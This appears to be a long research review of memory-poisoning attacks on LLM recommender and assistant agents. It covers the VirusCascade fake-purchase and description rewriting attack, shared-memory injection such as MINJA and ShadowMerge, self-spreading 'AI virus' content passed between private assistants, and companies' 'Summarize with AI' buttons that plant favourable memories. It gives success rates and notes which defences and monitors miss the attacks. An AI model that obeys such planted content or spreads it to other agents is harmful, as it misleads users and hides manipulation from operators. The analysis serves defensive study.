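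Timing explains only a little of the gap. If about 80% of the 30 users kept a phrase and the eight newcomers from the last round still had theirs, around 32 users would have carried a phrase at the end. Only about 15 had adopted the claim, so perhaps half of them had the words without the preference, and only the preference is of much use to a seller. For example, a description might call one album "emotionally charged" without saying that the user looks for emotional music.

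Hu and colleagues tested this independently and found weaker evidence of spread between users. They planted obscure ideas, such as an interest in Letterist cinema, an avant-garde film movement. Ideas that started in user memories reached item memories but did not pass easily from there to other users. Ideas that started in item descriptions reached users directly and then spread back to items.

The difference may lie in what the researchers planted. Praise such as "unforgettable performances" fits almost any CD, so the system has little reason to leave it out of a description, but an interest in Letterist cinema looks odd in most people's profiles. A claim about trusting brand N probably falls in between. Hu and colleagues also found that planted ideas spread better than altered spelling or word choice. Memory updates tended to correct the altered text but preserved ideas written in normal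 language.

### Promoting a product without access to anyone's memory

The probe shows that the route exists, but a seller can't write phrases into a user's starting description. Hao and colleagues therefore built an attack, VirusCascade, that uses only what a seller can control. It rewrites the description of a little-known product to mention the reasons people like popular ones. Fake accounts then buy popular products followed by the promoted one, which links it to items that many genuine users have in common. As before, the fake accounts were capped at 5% of the number of genuine users and six interactions each. Once the attack was in place, the recommender ran without further interference.

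The table shows the exposure rate E@20 in percent. The first number in each cell is for VirusCascade and the second is for the best of ten rival attacks in that setting.

| Products | AgentCF | AgentSEQ | AgentRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 37.4 / 9.1 | 46.5 / 7.1 | 54.5 / 38.0 |
| Films and TV | 24.0 / 15.0 | 30.0 / 27.0 | 38.0 / 23.0 |
| Car products | 27.0 / 18.0 | 55.0 / 48.0 | 35.0 / 30.0 |
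| Musical instruments | 75.8 / 58.6 | 86.9 / 56.6 | 78.8 / 55.6 |

The paper's headline result is a mean E@20 of 38.4% across only the CD and film datasets, 18.5 percentage points above the best rival. Across all four datasets, the mean is 49.1% and the lead is 16.9 points.

These results again don't include exposure without an attack, so VirusCascade's lead over other attacks doesn't show how much it raised exposure. The closest substitute for that baseline is the simplest attack in the comparison, in which fake accounts buy random products and then the promoted one, with its description unchanged. That attack had a mean exposure rate of 19.8% over the twelve settings, almost exactly what a random ranking of the 100 candidates would give. Against this rough baseline, VirusCascade raised exposure by about 29 percentage points.

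The gain seems smaller near the top of the list, where shoppers are more likely to look. For CDs and films, the promoted product reached the top 10 for 11.6% of users on average, compared with 4.2% under the random-purchase attack. A random ranking would put it there for 10% of users, so the attack made an obscure product about as visible as an average one. The attack worked far better for musical instruments, where the product reached the top 10 for more than half of users on all three systems.

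A shop might not notice either result. In tests of AgentCF with CDs, the top 20 included the item the user actually went on to buy 25% of the time under attack and 26% of the time without it. Twenty people who checked product descriptions for signs of manipulation flagged 21.9% of the rewritten ones and 19.3% of the originals.

### How much of the effect comes from item memories?

A high exposure rate doesn't prove that the claim spread among genuine users. The recommender reads the promoted product's memory when it ranks items for any shopper, so an edited description and a few fake purchases could raise the product's position without changing anyone else's memory. Hao and colleagues tested the attack with parts removed, and also on versions of the three recommenders that never update item memories. The table gives the mean E@20 across the three systems, in percent.

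| Version | CDs and vinyl | Films and TV |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 46.1 | 30.7 |
| Original description, planned fake purchases | 8.1 | 20.7 |
| Rewritten description, random fake purchases | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| Full attack, item memories never updated | 21.2 | 29.0 |

The attack needed both the new description and the planned purchases. Hao and colleagues conclude that the purchases mattered more in most settings. At the top-20 level, however, the results split evenly. The description mattered more for CDs on all three systems, and the purchases mattered more for films.

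Updating item memories more than doubled the exposure rate for CDs but made almost no difference for films. The comparison is approximate because the systems without updates may also differ in other ways that affect how they rank products.

In the film results, the fake accounts have no obvious way to influence anyone if item memories never change, so the 29.0% must come from the rewritten description. Yet the same description achieved only 7.7% when item memories did change and the fake purchases were random. Those purchases most likely lowered the figure by causing the system to rewrite the seller's text and add tastes that didn't suit the product. Updates to an item memory can therefore erase a planted claim as well as spread it, and the planned purchases may work partly because they help the claim survive.

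None of these tests measured how many genuine users' descriptions changed under the attack. The results are consistent with the claim taking a short route, from the fake accounts to the product's memory and then to each shopper's ranking. It is unclear whether the claim then spread further through shoppers like Ben. The evidence for that step comes from the probe and the work of Hu and colleagues.

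The attack's success also depended on which language model wrote the new description. Mean exposure across CDs and films was 38.4% with GPT-4o, 26.7% with Gemini 2.5 and 15.5% with Llama 3. The recommenders ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is closely related to GPT-4o. Hao and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't require the two models to match, but the result for Llama 3 is barely above the 14.6% that random fake purchases achieved in the same settings.

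### From 100 simulated users to a real shop

All of these experiments replayed recorded purchases, so a higher place on Ben's list brought brand N no extra sales. In a working shop, a higher place would bring more sales, and each sale would give the system another occasion to write about the earbuds. The simulations may therefore underestimate the spread.

Their small scale probably has the opposite effect. In the denser CD sample that Zhang and colleagues used, 100 users had made 800 purchases among 269 items, so about 3% of all possible user-item pairs were purchases. In their full dataset, the share was about 150 times lower, at 0.02%. A single item memory therefore connects a far larger share of users in such a sample than it would in a shop.

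Many people may still be within reach. The full CD dataset that Hao and colleagues sampled from has 112,395 users and an average of about 20 recorded buyers per item. The probe user apparently had three purchases in the data used to build memories, which gave it 12 direct neighbours, or 12% of the sample. In the full dataset, three average items would give it about 56 direct neighbours, or 0.05% of users. Each of those neighbours has bought about 12 other items, so up to 12,000 people could be two hops away.

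The share of those 12,000 who would adopt the claim could be lower than the quarter of hop-2 users who did in the experiment. An average item's memory would have to fit contributions from about 20 buyers into AgentCF's 50-word limit, so one buyer's phrase could more easily be lost. The purchases would also be spread over years.

In the closest test of scale, the number of fake accounts stayed at five while the population of CD buyers grew from 100 to 500. Mean exposure over the three systems fell from 46.1% to 12.4%, although the number of users the product reached rose from about 46 to 62. A seller who wanted to reach a fixed share of a shop's customers would probably need more fake accounts as the shop grew. Within a small population, each additional account soon raised exposure by less. On AgentCF with CDs, exposure was 17.1% with three accounts, 37.4% with five and 43.3% with twelve.

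Results also vary between research groups. Yang and colleagues reported that their DrunkAgent attack put the promoted CD first among ten candidates for 40.4% of AgentCF users, up from 5.1% without an attack. In tests by Hao and colleagues, however, DrunkAgent got the promoted CD into the top 20 for only 1.0% of AgentCF users. Hao and colleagues used longer candidate lists and a different language model, which may explain some of the gap, but the difference is large enough that it is worth waiting for another group to repeat the VirusCascade tests.

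Hu and colleagues confirm that planted content moves between users and items in AgentCF, but did not test VirusCascade. In their main experiments, the attacker controlled a quarter of the users and items, a much larger share than Hao and colleagues allowed. They also used only 100 users and one film dataset, and did not test statistically whether their results were consistent over repeated runs.

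They found that recommenders built on newer language models were harder to contaminate. They suggest that these models have more knowledge of the world and more chances to correct misinformation when they update a profile. This may help less against a planted taste, because general knowledge can contradict a false claim about a film but doesn't include whether Ben trusts brand N.

Developers continue to build on item memories that change. In *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026), a recommender modelled on AgentCF keeps updating them while it ranks products, and lets each item generate a promotional message for the particular user. *RecNet* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes changes in one user's preferences to similar users and items, even if no purchase connects them. Each recipient has a filter of text rules that guides which changes it accepts. The system ranked CDs, office products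 and musical instruments more accurately than AgentCF did. In such a design, Ana's planted line could reach Ben before they had bought anything in common, so hop distance in the purchase network would no longer be a good guide to who is at risk.

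## What happens when many users draw on one shared memory?

A planted entry in a shared memory can influence anyone whose request retrieves it, even if they have no purchases in common with the person it came from. In tests on general-purpose agents, a single message from one ordinary account produced the attacker's intended answer to 93.8% of related requests from other users. The evidence on recommenders is less direct. In tests of three recommenders that pool what they learn, developers measured how much accuracy this adds but did not plant a false preference to see how far it would spread.

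### Why recommenders share memory

An agent has little data on a shopper who has bought only two things, so its memory of similar people is especially useful. *MemRec* (2026), one of the three recommenders, improved recommendations most for people with short histories. For the least active users, it put the right book first 91.4% more often than a language model with no memory. That figure combines the benefit of having any memory with the benefit of sharing one.

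In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ShareMem, their system that lets web-navigating agents reuse other users' records of how to carry out a task. When a user's own history contained nothing from the website in question, sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 4.10 percentage points. The gain shrank to 1.30 points when users' own histories covered about half of the tasks, and it disappeared when they covered nearly all.

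Newcomers have the most to gain from a shared memory. They are probably also the most exposed to a planted claim in it, because they have few recorded preferences to contradict the claim.

### MemRec: a click that changes other people's memories

MemRec links its user and item memories in a network of interactions. One language model manages the memories and another ranks the products.

Before a recommendation, a set of rules picks 16 neighbours, either users or items, connected to the shopper. The memory model condenses information about them into seven short statements of taste, each with a confidence score and a list of the neighbours that support it. For a neighbouring user, this information is only the titles of the last three items they interacted with, so other people's written memories don't enter directly. For a neighbouring item, it includes part of the item's memory text, which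 earlier buyers may have influenced.

The more direct route opens after a click. In slightly simplified notation, the memory model then produces

$$\{\Delta M_{\text{neigh}}\} \leftarrow \text{LM}_{\text{Mem}}(M_{\text{collab}};\ M_u;\ M_i;\ N_u)$$

where $M_u$ and $M_i$ are the memories of the user who clicked and the item they clicked on, $M_{\text{collab}}$ is the set of seven statements, $N_u$ is the list of neighbours, and $\Delta M_{\text{neigh}}$ is the set of changes to the neighbours' memories. The same call also updates the user's and the item's own memories. If Ana's memory contains the line "I trust brand N for audio", the model reads that line while it rewrites Ben's memory. Ben doesn't have to buy or click on anything.

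In an example from *MemRec*, User 2057, a fantasy fan, clicked on the graphic novel *Attack on Titan*. The system then updated the memory of User 4023, who was recorded as a reader of humorous novels about teenagers, to add that this reader appreciates emotional depth and may enjoy humour mixed with serious themes. That may be a good guess, but the new memory presents it as User 4023's own taste and doesn't mention that it came from someone else's click. A planted preference could lose its source in the same way.

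Each click can change only the memories of immediate neighbours. But once Ben's memory has changed, the model will read the new version when Ben clicks on something, so a claim could spread in stages to more distant users.

In a sample of 1,000 book readers, the full system ranked the right book first among ten candidates for 52.7% of them. This fell to 50.5% when the system didn't spread updates to neighbours, and to 47.5% when it didn't read from neighbours before recommending. Without spreading updates, the right book reached the top five slightly more often (81.4% against 80.3%). A shop worried about planted content could therefore stop spreading updates and keep most of the benefit of sharing.

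The developers tested the system by adding random fake items to users' histories. When the fakes made up 30%, the right book still came first for 49.1% of readers. This is little evidence of how a planted preference would behave, because it would be consistent rather than random, and would start in one person's memory and affect someone else's recommendations. MemRec's rules for choosing neighbours are also unlikely to stop it. They kept only 311 outdated items, compared with 1,188 under a generic rule, but in the experiments they relied on signals such as the age of an interaction and the number of shared purchases. A neighbour with a false claim in its memory could score well on both.

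### AMEM4Rec: one pool of behaviour patterns

*AMEM4Rec* (Nguyen, Kieu and Le, 2026) stores what it learns from all users in one shared memory. It moves along each user's history three items at a time and gives the items' titles and categories to a language model, which writes a short explanation of the behaviour and a more general pattern. For example, given running shoes, earbuds and a phone armband, the model might write that some people buy light gear for running.

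The system then compares the new pattern with the five most similar ones in the pool, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. If all five score below 0.55, it stores the new pattern as a separate entry. If at least three score 0.9 or more, it updates the old entries without storing the new pattern. In most other cases it does both. For the updates, a language model checks which old entries belong with the new pattern and replaces them with rewritten versions. The researchers instruct the model to aim to update 50% to 80% of the entries it considers.

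A planted pattern that closely resembled existing ones would therefore never get its own entry. It would remain only as altered wording in patterns that came from other people. In Yang and colleagues' terms, this is propagation without persistence. An operator who searched the pool for the original entry would find nothing.

Sellers can influence the shared pool through product titles and categories, and fake accounts can do so through the order in which they buy products. Reviews and long descriptions don't enter the pool, so an attacker has little text in which to claim that something is trustworthy. Once a pattern is in the pool, it may reach any user with a similar recent history, because the ranking model reads the five patterns that best match that history.

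In tests with 300 sampled users and 20 candidates per list, AMEM4Rec ranked the right CD first in 24% of cases, compared with 17% for a language model without a memory. For video games, the figures were 39% and 37%. NDCG@10 scores a ranking from 0 to 1, and the score is higher the nearer the right item is to the top of the first ten. For newcomers with only two or three interactions, the shared pool raised this score from 0.5728 to 0.6128 for video games but only from 0.4269 to 0.4277 for CDs.

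When Nguyen and colleagues also turned off the linking and rewriting of entries, the right video game came first in 35% of cases instead of 39%. This comparison measures the value of merging patterns, but probably not the whole value of sharing, because the reduced system could apparently still retrieve patterns from other users' histories.

The researchers did not test planted content, but one of their results suggests that merging can spread mistakes even when every user is honest. When they removed the model's check on which entries belong together, the system rewrote entries more often and its rankings got worse, with NDCG@10 for video games falling from 0.6108 to 0.5736. They attribute this to unrelated patterns spreading through the pool.

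### CoVeMem: sharing through numbers

CoVeMem, the hybrid that Chen and colleagues built, keeps each user's text profile private and shares only the vectors. Each profile comes from that user's own purchases and reviews. The vectors come from a model called LightGCN, which trains on everyone's interactions together, so one person's purchase can shift the vectors of the product, its other buyers and the other things they bought.

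Ana's planted sentence can't reach Ben in this design, but her purchases can affect his recommendations. If the sentence leads her to buy brand N's earbuds repeatedly, those purchases go into the next round of training, as would purchases by fake accounts. Chen and colleagues freeze the vectors after training, so a new purchase has no effect on them until the shop retrains the model. Its influence then lasts until the shop retrains without it, and nobody could find that influence by reading the memory.

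On Yelp, a dataset of reviews of restaurants and other local businesses, adding the shared vectors raised the rate of correct first choices from 43.4% to 54.0%. Vectors from four other training methods gave rates from 43.7% to 55.7%, so the benefit depends heavily on the training method.

The difference was much larger on Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. CoVeMem was right 77.3% of the time and MemRec 30.9%, but ranking the candidates by popularity was right 67.3% of the time. Much of what the shared vectors add there may therefore be information about which books are popular, and fake purchases can make a product look popular. Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of fake purchases or any other planted content.

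### One ordinary account, many affected users

MINJA is a more direct attack on shared memory in general-purpose agents. It targets agents that save their past reasoning as examples for later tasks. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes the attacker as a normal user whose queries lead the agent to write faulty reasoning into the shared store. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves that record and follows its reasoning. Sharma reports that storage succeeds about 98% of the time and the attack succeeds about 76% to 99% of the time.

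Sharma also tested a query-only attack on simulated company knowledge bases. The agent wrote the false record itself, as in MINJA, and the attack succeeded in 65.3% of trials when the system had no defence. A shopping agent that saved its reasoning could be vulnerable in the same way. If it stored "chose brand N because runners trust it" after serving Ana, it might reuse that reasoning for Ben.

In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) attacked shared memories that store facts as links in a graph. Each link connects a subject to a value through a relation, as in "running earbuds, recommended brand, P". The attacker sends one message that leads the system to store a conflicting link, such as "running earbuds, recommended brand, N". The memory keeps both links. When another user asks about running earbuds, the model may receive both and have to choose between them.

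The researchers built three assistants on the graph version of Mem0, one each for shopping, medical questions and workplace tasks. They ran the shopping assistant on WebShop, a simulated online store, for 40 rounds, each with a fresh memory. In every round, the memory received 20 interactions on other subjects, one honest interaction on the target subject, and then the attacker's message. The assistant then answered five related requests and ten unrelated ones.

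Across the three assistants, the attack succeeded in 93.8% of related requests, 50.3 percentage points above the best earlier attack. The earlier attacks used text designed for simpler memory systems, and the system often failed to turn it into a link, attached it to the wrong subject, or didn't retrieve it. The new attack had almost no effect on unrelated tasks, so an operator who monitored only overall quality would probably miss it.

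Luo and colleagues wrote each message for a particular subject and tuned it to survive extraction and retrieval, so ordinary advertising should do much worse. The planted link also had little competition, since only one earlier legitimate interaction covered the same subject. A real shop would have far more records about a popular type of product, though perhaps not about an obscure one.

### Contamination without an attacker

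A shared memory can mislead an agent even when everyone who contributes to it is honest. ShareMem is designed to prevent this by sharing only methods, such as how to compare delivery options, and keeping preferences, such as a dislike of spicy food, in each user's own memory. Hu and colleagues compared it with a version that also retrieved other users' preferences. That version labelled each borrowed preference with its source, included an instruction not to treat it as the current user's, and reserved seven of ten places for the user's own preferences.

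Their test closest to recommendation covered 771 tasks in food delivery, visits to local businesses and travel. The table gives the average success rate over three trials, in percent.

| Model | User's own memory only | Shared methods added | Shared methods and other people's preferences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 26.9 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 22.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 18.3 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
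| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.9 | 23.1 | 23.0 |

Shared methods helped all four models. Adding other users' preferences took away some or all of that gain, though very little for Gemini. Some of the loss may have occurred because those preferences took up three places in the retrieved set. But the researchers also found failed outputs in which agents applied other users' preferences despite the labels and instructions. When no places were reserved for the current user's preferences, they made up fewer than two of the ten retrieved on average, and performance fell further.

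This finding is a problem for recommenders, because sharing people's tastes is a main reason to pool their memories. A shop that adopted ShareMem's division would lose much of that benefit. It could instead store other users' tastes separately from the shopper's own and label them as guesses, but the agents in this test had similar labels and sometimes ignored them.

Poor records also did more damage when agents shared them. In the website test, Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own, less reliable attempts. The rate of correct steps fell by 5.90 points with shared memory and by 1.53 points with local memory. The shared records usually came from the same website as the task, whereas the local ones came from other sites. Shared records are useful because they are more relevant to the task, which is probably also why their errors did more damage.

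### Fifty people out of 10,000

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A shop has 10,000 users and one shared pool, which contains the planted pattern "runners prefer brand N's earbuds". In a given week, each user makes one request. The system retrieves the pattern for 2% of them, and in a quarter of those cases the agent changes its suggestion as a result:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.25 = 50$$

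The planted pattern changes what 50 people see that week, whereas the same claim in one user's private memory would affect only that user. The assumption that agents follow the pattern a quarter of the time is close to what Yang and colleagues found for ordinary planted text in most of the memory systems they tested.

The number of people who see a changed suggestion over time depends on who retrieves the pattern. If the same 200 runners retrieve it every week, about 189 of them will have seen a changed suggestion after ten weeks, and the total cannot exceed 200. If a new random 2% of users retrieve it each week, the total after ten weeks is about 489 and continues to grow. These estimates treat each week as independent, so they are too high if some people's agents consistently ignore the pattern.

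A shop could easily miss an effect this small, because 9,950 people see no change in the first week. The retrieved share matters more than the size of the pool, and a seller would care mainly about reaching people about to buy earbuds.

### What other users' records could dilute

Legitimate records dilute a planted one only if they compete with it for retrieval. Sharma cites Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, who found that attacks worked less well when the store already contained legitimate memories. But Sharma also reports that AgentPoison succeeded 62% of the time with one planted entry in a database of about 23,000. In another attack, MemoryGraft, 10 planted entries in a store of 110 made up 48% of what the system retrieved, about five times their share of the store.

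This is because notes are retrieved by their similarity to the request. In the invented shop, adding 10,000 honest notes about tents would leave the number of affected people at 50. Adding enough honest notes about running earbuds to cut the retrieval rate from 2% to 0.5% would reduce that number to about 12.

Sharma's own experiments show how much competing records can help if the system gives them an equal chance. An attacker with a valid account succeeded in 93% to 100% of trials without a defence. With the defence, the system found the most relevant entries, drew five of them at random and generated an answer, and did this five times. A language model then judged the answers, and the system returned one that matched the most common verdict. If one of $m$ relevant entries is planted, the chance that it appears in any one draw is $q = 5/m$. If every draw that includes it produces a bad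 answer, the chance that bad answers win the vote is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}q^j(1-q)^{5-j}$$

This gives 41.5% for 11 relevant entries and 10.4% for 20. The measured rates were a little lower, at 37.8% and 8.0%. An attacker can undo much of the benefit by planting more entries, since three among 20 would raise the limit to about 68%. The vote also depends on a judge that can detect a bad answer, and a list with brand N's earbuds at the top may look reasonable.

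Shared vectors combine evidence from many purchases, so one more buyer should make little difference to a product that already has thousands. But most catalogues contain many products with very few purchases. In the training data that Chen and colleagues used, the average item had 1.74 recorded interactions in the books dataset, 1.96 on Yelp and 10.54 on Goodreads. Five fake purchases would outnumber the genuine ones for an average product in the books and Yelp datasets. Sellers also have the most reason to promote little-known products.

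Merging text is less predictable than combining numbers, because a language model doesn't weigh each user's contribution equally. ShareMem's consolidation step reduced the methods learned from three sets of coding conversations to 40, 17 and 1 shared entries. When the system only added entries, the same sets produced between 462 and 493. Such heavy condensing would probably remove many claims from a single user, but a claim that stayed in the only remaining entry would have no other entries to compete with.

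## Can planted content pass between agents that keep separate memories?

Planted content can pass between agents that share no memory if the agents exchange messages or their users exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested private assistants and found that content hidden in one file reached the memory of a fourth assistant in 24% to 76% of runs, depending on the language model. The attack used an outside service to refresh the content at each transfer. In a smaller test on another model without that service, the content reached the fourth assistant in 5% of runs. None of the studies described here measured product suggestions, so their relevance to recommenders is an inference.

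### What a chain requires

Suppose Ana's assistant has stored the line about trusting brand N. She asks it to write a kit list for her running club, and Ben asks his own assistant to read the list. The claim enters the memory of Ben's assistant only if Ana's assistant puts it in the list and Ben's assistant then stores it. For the claim to spread further, Ben's assistant has to write it into something Cleo's assistant reads, and Cleo's assistant has to store it too.

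Unlike a shared memory, separate stores require another write, another reading and another decision to store for every new person. If $k$ other assistants each read one file from Ana's assistant, $w$ is the chance that a file carries the claim, and $s$ is the chance that a reader's assistant stores it, then Ana's assistant passes the claim to

$$R = k \times w \times s$$

others on average. The number of affected assistants grows while $R$ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Epidemiologists call $R$ the reproduction number.

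### The million-agent simulation of 2024

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to one million agents that chatted in pairs. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small image-reading model, and kept its own album of recent images. In every round, half the agents each picked an image from their album and asked a partner about it. The partner answered and added the image to its own album. The researchers planted an image altered so that agents would pick it whatever the subject and produce a harmful sentence when they saw it.

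Let $c$ be the share of agents with the image in their album. A questioner that has it passes it to a partner without it with probability $\beta$. An agent loses the image in any given round with probability $\gamma$, because a full album drops its oldest picture. The share then changes as

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The first term counts new carriers and is halved because only the answering half of the agents can receive the image in any round. The second term counts carriers that lose the image. If $\beta > 2\gamma$, the share of carriers settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, however few agents had the image at the start. If $\beta \leq 2\gamma$, the share falls to zero.

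The threshold is equivalent to $R > 1$. A carrier keeps the image for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average and asks the questions in half of them, so while carriers are rare, it passes the image to $R = \beta/(2\gamma)$ others on average.

With invented values of $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, each early carrier would pass the image to three others on average, and the share of agents carrying it would settle at two thirds. If one agent in 1,000 had the image at the start, half would have it after about 38 rounds. If $\beta$ were 0.15 instead, each carrier would pass the image to only 0.75 others on average, and once carriers were rare, their number would halve about every 28 rounds until none were left.

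In the largest simulation, almost all of the million agents had produced the harmful sentence after 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's summary describes an attack that starts from a single agent, but this run began with the image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation. The equation implies that starting from a single agent would add about 14 rounds if every transfer succeeded and no image was ever lost. Smaller runs with 256 agents did start from a single agent.

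Shorter memories slowed the spread. In one setting, cutting the album from ten images to two lowered the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 from 88.9% to 56.1%. With two images, the share still passed 90% by about round 23.

This simulation is a poor model of a written preference, because the albums stored each image unchanged and no agent had to summarize or describe it. When Gu and colleagues tried to start the spread with a written prompt instead, the prompt affected no agents. More recent studies have tested whether planted text can survive being rewritten by each agent.

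### Files passed between private assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* is closer to Ana and Ben's situation. It simulated 36 workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 people. Every person had an assistant with a private memory file, and the assistants could not message one another. Content could travel only when one person's assistant wrote a file and another person asked their assistant to read it.

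At the start, one file contained planted text. The text combined a goal, which could be as mild as a false note that the user prefers a certain soft drink, with directions for passing it on. An assistant that followed the directions sent each new file to the attacker's service, which inserted a complete copy of the planted text.

At hop 1 in the table, the first assistant stores the goal after reading the original file, so hop 2 is the first transfer from one user's memory to another's. The last column shows the estimated chance that a chain continues from one hop to the next, corrected for chains that stopped only because the simulation ended.

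| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, about half of the surviving chains ended every two hops. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, nearly all chains continued until the simulation reached its time limit or had no unaffected assistants left.

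When the goal failed to spread, it was mostly because assistants left it out of the new files they wrote. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B repeated the goal in 83% to 86% of their new files, and the other two models did so about half as often. As a result, only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read contained it. Assistants that did read a file containing the goal usually stored it, in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and in every case with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Once they had stored it, they still had it in essentially every check, up to 15 time steps later.

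The researchers also tested a version without the outside service, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In this test, they counted an assistant only if it had stored both the goal and the directions for spreading it. The content reached hop 1 in 38% of runs, hop 2 in 30%, hop 3 in 12% and hop 4 in 5%. Again, the attacker's main problem was that assistants left out the planted text. They omitted it from 32% of their new files at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, although the later figures are based on few files. The copies that got through were mostly intact.

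In this version, how often the content spread also depended on the type of work. It reached a second assistant in 50% of runs set in healthcare operations, where people routinely hand over structured briefings, but in only 10% of runs about personal productivity. Shopping is probably closer to personal productivity, since shoppers seldom write briefings.

Three larger simulations again used the outside service, with 30 assistants and three planted files each. The goal reached 60% to 100% of assistants, and the longest chains had eight hops. Assistants affected early passed the goal to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model, so $R$ was above 1. But the total grew by only about one assistant every two time steps, rather than exponentially as in the 2024 simulation, because the rate at which people exchanged files limited the spread. Just over half of the affected assistants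 passed the goal to nobody, while the fifth that spread it most caused 69% of transfers. One widely read file affected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps.

These results required a lot of tuning. The researchers used an AI agent to refine the planted text separately for each model, which took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 because of its cost, when the planted text was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of runs. They did not test the strongest models available.

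### Messages between agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that talk to each other directly. Each agent had its own isolated workspace and lost its conversation history after every session, but kept a memory file and a "soul" file. The soul file describes the agent's identity and goals, and the system loads it at the start of each session. The researchers planted content in the first agent's soul file, let that agent exchange messages with a new one, and repeated the process with the agents that had taken up the content.

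Some of the planted content included instructions to perform an action and pass the instruction on. One action was to create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency. Across four actions, the first agent passed the instruction on in 61% of meetings. Later carriers did so in 55% of meetings if they had saved it in their soul file, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. Most failures among carriers that had saved it elsewhere occurred because they never raised the subject.

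About 88% of later carriers used the soul file, so the average success rate was about 50%. At that rate, content would keep spreading if each carrier met more than two new agents. The soul file is always in the agent's context, as are Letta's core memory and AgentCF's current user descriptions. A recommender that exchanged messages with other agents might therefore pass content on in a similar way.

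Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the receiving agent's soul file prevented nearly all of the spread. Agents with other tasks often forgot to pass the content on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread it even when the content was in its own soul file, whereas GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When agents had to communicate through posts on a mock social network, the content never got past the first agent it reached, except in a version that also relied on conventional malicious software.

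### Passing on an opinion in different words

All of these attacks depend on the next agent copying something, so the text has to keep the instruction that causes the copying. A favourable opinion of a product can spread without such an instruction, because giving advice is already part of an assistant's job. Ana's kit list might call brand N's earbuds a safe choice. Ben's assistant might note that the running club recommends them, and later help Ben write to Cleo that brand N is worth a look. The three texts share no sentence, but each could lead the next assistant to rank brand N higher.

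The opinion may become more persuasive as it passes between agents. Ben's note correctly names the club as its source, which makes a seller's claim look like advice from friends. Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which assistants' notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. An opinion may also spread without being stated. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which harmless conversations containing specially chosen words shifted agents' preferences for particular animals.

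Mild content also seems to spread more easily than harmful content. When *Share-Borne AI Virus* used only goals that would compromise security, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna runs in which the content reached a second assistant fell from 57% to 33%. A preference is harder to detect, too. The paper's screening model flagged nearly all stored instructions from the attack but missed four of five false beliefs stored without an instruction.

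But an opinion can also lose its meaning as its wording changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed planted ideologies through up to ten hops, and some faded while the messages kept spreading. In one chain, a claim that agents depend on American technology became a claim that they depend on Linux. The versions that kept their meaning usually included an instruction to copy at least part of the text exactly. "Trust brand N" could similarly become "choose a brand with good reviews", which wouldn't help the seller of brand N. A brand name may survive better than an ideology because it is short and specific, but nobody has tested this.

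These studies measured outcomes other than recommendations. Gu and colleagues counted exact matches to harmful sentences. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined agents' files, actions and answers to questions about ideology. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured what memories and files contained, not whether an assistant that had stored a false drink preference later suggested that drink. The difference matters because an agent can store planted text without adopting the opinion in it. One agent kept the cryptocurrency advert because it liked the idea of a tradition passed between agents, but dismissed the tip itself as noise.

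As a rough guide to what an opinion would need, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the planted goal in about 40% of new files, and readers stored it 69% of the time. With those rates,

$$R = k \times 0.40 \times 0.69 \approx 0.28k$$

so the chain would grow only if each assistant's writing about audio equipment reached at least four others. The true number is probably higher, because the rates come from text that told assistants to repeat it. Few shoppers write about headphones for that many people, so most chains would soon end, but a club's kit list or a popular gift guide could reach dozens of assistants in a single step.

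## What has been seen in assistants that people already use?

Companies are already trying to plant recommendations in the memories of ChatGPT, Copilot and other assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies, each meant to make an assistant remember the company favourably. In a separate study, researchers planted false memories in ChatGPT and Claude through the same websites that ordinary users visit. Neither group measured how many real users received different recommendations as a result.

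### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

Microsoft published its study of "Summarize with AI" buttons in February 2026. The prefilled prompts in the study ask for a summary but also tell the assistant to trust the company that placed the button or to recommend that company first.

The researchers found these prompts while reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. The companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and food. The post lists links that open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, one real website in Microsoft's screenshots had six buttons side by side, and the sixth was for Google AI.

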